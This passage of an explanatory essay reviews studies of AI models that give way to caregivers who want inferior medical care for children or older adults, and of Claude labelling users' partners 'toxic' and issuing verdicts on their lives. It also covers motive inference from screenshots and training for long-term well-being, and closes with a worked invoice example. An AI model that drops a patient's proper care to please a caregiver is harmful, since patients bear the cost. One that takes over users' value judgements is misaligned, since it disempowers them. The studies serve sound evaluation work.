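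The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. On a matched subset, their ratings showed that a stated preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 in the judging model's ratings. The trainees' ratings still support the main result, but the effect may be smaller than the table shows. The simulated caregivers were also designed to keep asking for the same thing, while real ones might accept a good explanation.

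Mishra and colleagues also compared caregivers with patients who asked for themselves, using 112 of the cases about older adults. A preference for the inferior action raised the failure rate by 33.4 points when it came from an adult child and by 35.4 points when it came from the patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the two situations are morally different, because an older man who understands the risk may refuse a treatment for himself, whereas a daughter who finds the treatment inconvenient is choosing for someone else. Only 12.6% of the failing replies to caregivers who wanted the inferior action asked what the patient wanted or advised finding out.

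Failures were most common when caregivers emphasised practical difficulties. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate reached 65.2% in these cases, compared with 33.9% when caregivers expressed only a preference. A daughter who says she can't manage three visits a day may face a real constraint. An assistant should take that seriously and look for another safe arrangement she can manage, rather than dropping the care.

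In the cases about children, the researchers added a sentence telling the assistant to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. This helped but left many failures. When caregivers with a distinct way of arguing wanted the inferior action, the failure rate fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the assistant rules on how people live

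Too much correction is harder to study, because a person who feels judged may leave the conversation. The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect users' privacy.

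They looked for three ways an assistant might lead people away from the truth or from their own values: confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, and taking over decisions and actions that ought to express what the user cares about. Each occurred in a severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least one of the three in a moderate or severe form, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

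Claude sometimes called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story, and told users to leave without first helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. Sharma and colleagues argue that even a well-meant verdict can disempower someone if it replaces a judgement they should reach from their own values.

However, the study is weak evidence of uninvited correction, because users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and the verdicts were mostly about other people. It is better evidence of how assistants behave when someone gives them the authority to judge. The worker could give her assistant that authority by asking whether she is wasting her life on invoices. The assistant can tell her how many hours she spends on them, but whether those hours are a waste depends on what she would do with them otherwise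 and whether she minds the work.

The ratings are also approximate. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" case rated "moderate" would fall within that margin.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. By the time users express regret, a company that learns from immediate ratings may already have counted the advice as a success.

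### What each failure leaves in the logs

| Failure | What the log shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant clings to an old pattern | The user repeats a request, or the finished document differs from the instruction | Give the same instruction without the history |
| The assistant yields to a caregiver | The advice changes although nobody has mentioned a new fact about the patient | Run the same case with a caregiver who states no preference |
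| The assistant rules on the user's life | A firm verdict follows "am I wrong?", with no question about what the user values | Ask consenting users weeks later whether they regret acting on it |
| The assistant keeps correcting a habit | A suggestion returns after the user has refused it | Count repeats that follow no change in the facts |

Task completion and user satisfaction, two common measures of success, miss much of this. In Yang's experiment, 86.7% of people with the altered letter sent a letter, almost the same as the 88.3% who sent the right one, so a count of completed tasks would show no problem. A satisfied caregiver may give a high rating to advice that harms the patient. Evaluators have to compare what the person asked for with what the assistant produced, and record separately who bears the consequences.

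### Looking for the motive behind a habit

An assistant that watches someone for days might work out why she has a habit. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this. One model turns screenshots of a person's computer into plain observations. A second model groups each day's observations, looking for repeated patterns and tensions, and proposes a motive for each group. It then does the same with the motives from several days.

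An observation can belong to more than one group. Someone who handles many administrative tasks and has also volunteered for extra duties may be taking on too much. Someone with the same tasks and a lot of unfinished important work may be using the tasks to put that work off. The method can keep both explanations, but it still has to infer them from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants.

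Nine people rated statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to +3, from this method and from an earlier one that sticks closer to facts. For revealing something important about the person, the new statements averaged 1.17 and the earlier method's averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the earlier method's 1.72. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but a study of nine people could have missed a real loss. The participants were the only judges, and people often recognise themselves in a plausible description whether or not it explains what they do.

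When a system guesses at a person's motives, a wrong guess can come across as a reproach. From screenshots showing that a man cooked with friends and also had research to do, the system inferred that the cooking was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, though he briefly wondered whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much". The screenshots could show how long he spent cooking, but not how much his friends mattered to him. The system observed another participant only during spring break, which skewed her results.

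Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people want suggestions based on these motives. Their assistant, Dawn, watched 12 other people for at least four days and proposed ways to help without being asked for help with a particular task. For a student writing a report on AI and social media, suggestions based on the task alone included an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between websites when she felt unsure of her work, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with planned breaks.

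Participants rated 140 such suggestions, 70 of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's suggestions scored higher for meeting participants' underlying needs (4.60 compared with 3.84), and both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Knowing someone's motive seems to make a suggestion more fitting without making it less practical.

These ratings don't show that people would welcome the suggestions in the middle of their work. Participants had signed up to evaluate them, so they lost nothing by being interrupted. A programmer tracking down an error might dismiss the same idea, and one trying to learn might not want the finished code at all. An unrequested suggestion about a person's character, such as that she avoids difficult work, is also harder to ignore or forget than an offer to make an outline.

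A helper can use such a guess to decide what to ask, without presenting the guess as a diagnosis. It could ask the student whether smaller steps would help and not mention its theory about her browsing. If she wants to know why it asked, it should tell her what it observed and let her correct it.

### Training for what happens after the conversation

The proposal that assistants move from a nudge to an open challenge is part of a larger argument about training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies train assistants largely on which of two replies people prefer at the time. This works for replies a person can judge at once, such as a summary or a piece of code, but less well for advice about relationships or long-term goals, where the answer a person prefers may not be the one that helps.

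One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply the first time. After several weeks of such replies, the user may have put off facing the situation, but rating any single reply would not reveal that.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Researchers could follow up with consenting users after days or weeks to measure regret or progress towards a goal. These results arrive late and are expensive to collect, so a model could learn to predict them from part of a conversation, and the company could use the predictions in training.

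The obvious objection is paternalism, since someone has to decide what well-being is, and a coach can become coercive. In response, the paper proposes that users choose the mode, see a short explanation based on their own goals whenever the assistant pushes back, and be able to overrule it or switch modes. It acknowledges that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen layout can still steer people, and proposes that auditors examine those choices too.

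Choosing a coach is a form of advance consent, so it is a good answer to the objection that the assistant interferes without permission. It is a weaker answer to the knowledge problem. Suppose the company rewards advice that people don't regret. Mary would have been content with either health plan, so she would report no regret whichever one the assistant picked, and her answer wouldn't show that it had advised her well.

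The paper's comparison to a diligent parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy is less persuasive than its others, because a parent has authority over a child that no assistant has over an adult. A therapist or mentor is a better model, because the client can leave. The proposed mode is also untested, since the paper reports no experiment with it.

It would change little for the worker's invoices. Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference remains a reasonable goal for productivity tasks, and copying figures is one. If she said that working on Friday evenings was straining her marriage, the same half hour would bear on how she wants to live, and she might then prefer a coach.

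### A Friday task, step by step

To handle the invoices well, an assistant would wait until it had seen the pattern for several weeks and the worker had saved her spreadsheet. It could then say, "You copy these figures by hand every Friday. Do you check anything as you go?" The question is about what she does rather than her motives.

She replies that she compares each price with the previous month's and that she caught a supplier charging twice in spring. So she is checking the invoices as well as copying them, and an assistant that only copied the figures would have removed the check without either of them noticing.

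The assistant can now make a better offer: "I could fill in the sheet and list every changed price or repeated charge for you to approve. It would take about an hour to set up and save you about 20 minutes a week." She thinks it over and says she would rather go through them herself. The assistant says that's fine, checks her totals as she asked, and doesn't repeat the offer the following Friday.

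The assistant should record her answer narrowly and show her the note. A useful note would be "In March, chose to copy about 40 invoices by hand because she checks prices as she types." "Dislikes automation" would be a guess about her character and could affect how the assistant responds to unrelated requests. She should be able to correct or delete the note.

In November her company buys a competitor, and the number of invoices rises to 200. Copying them would take two and a half hours, while checking a completed sheet would take 50 minutes. This is a good reason for the assistant to ask again: "You have 200 invoices now instead of 40. Would you like to reconsider having me fill in the sheet?" It could also ask again if a colleague now had to stay late waiting for the spreadsheet, but a sales campaign for the assistant's new features wouldn't be a good reason to do so.

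If she refuses again, the assistant should add the new number to its note and drop the subject. If one Friday she asks it to copy the figures, it should copy them and list the changed prices, without reminding her of what she said in March.
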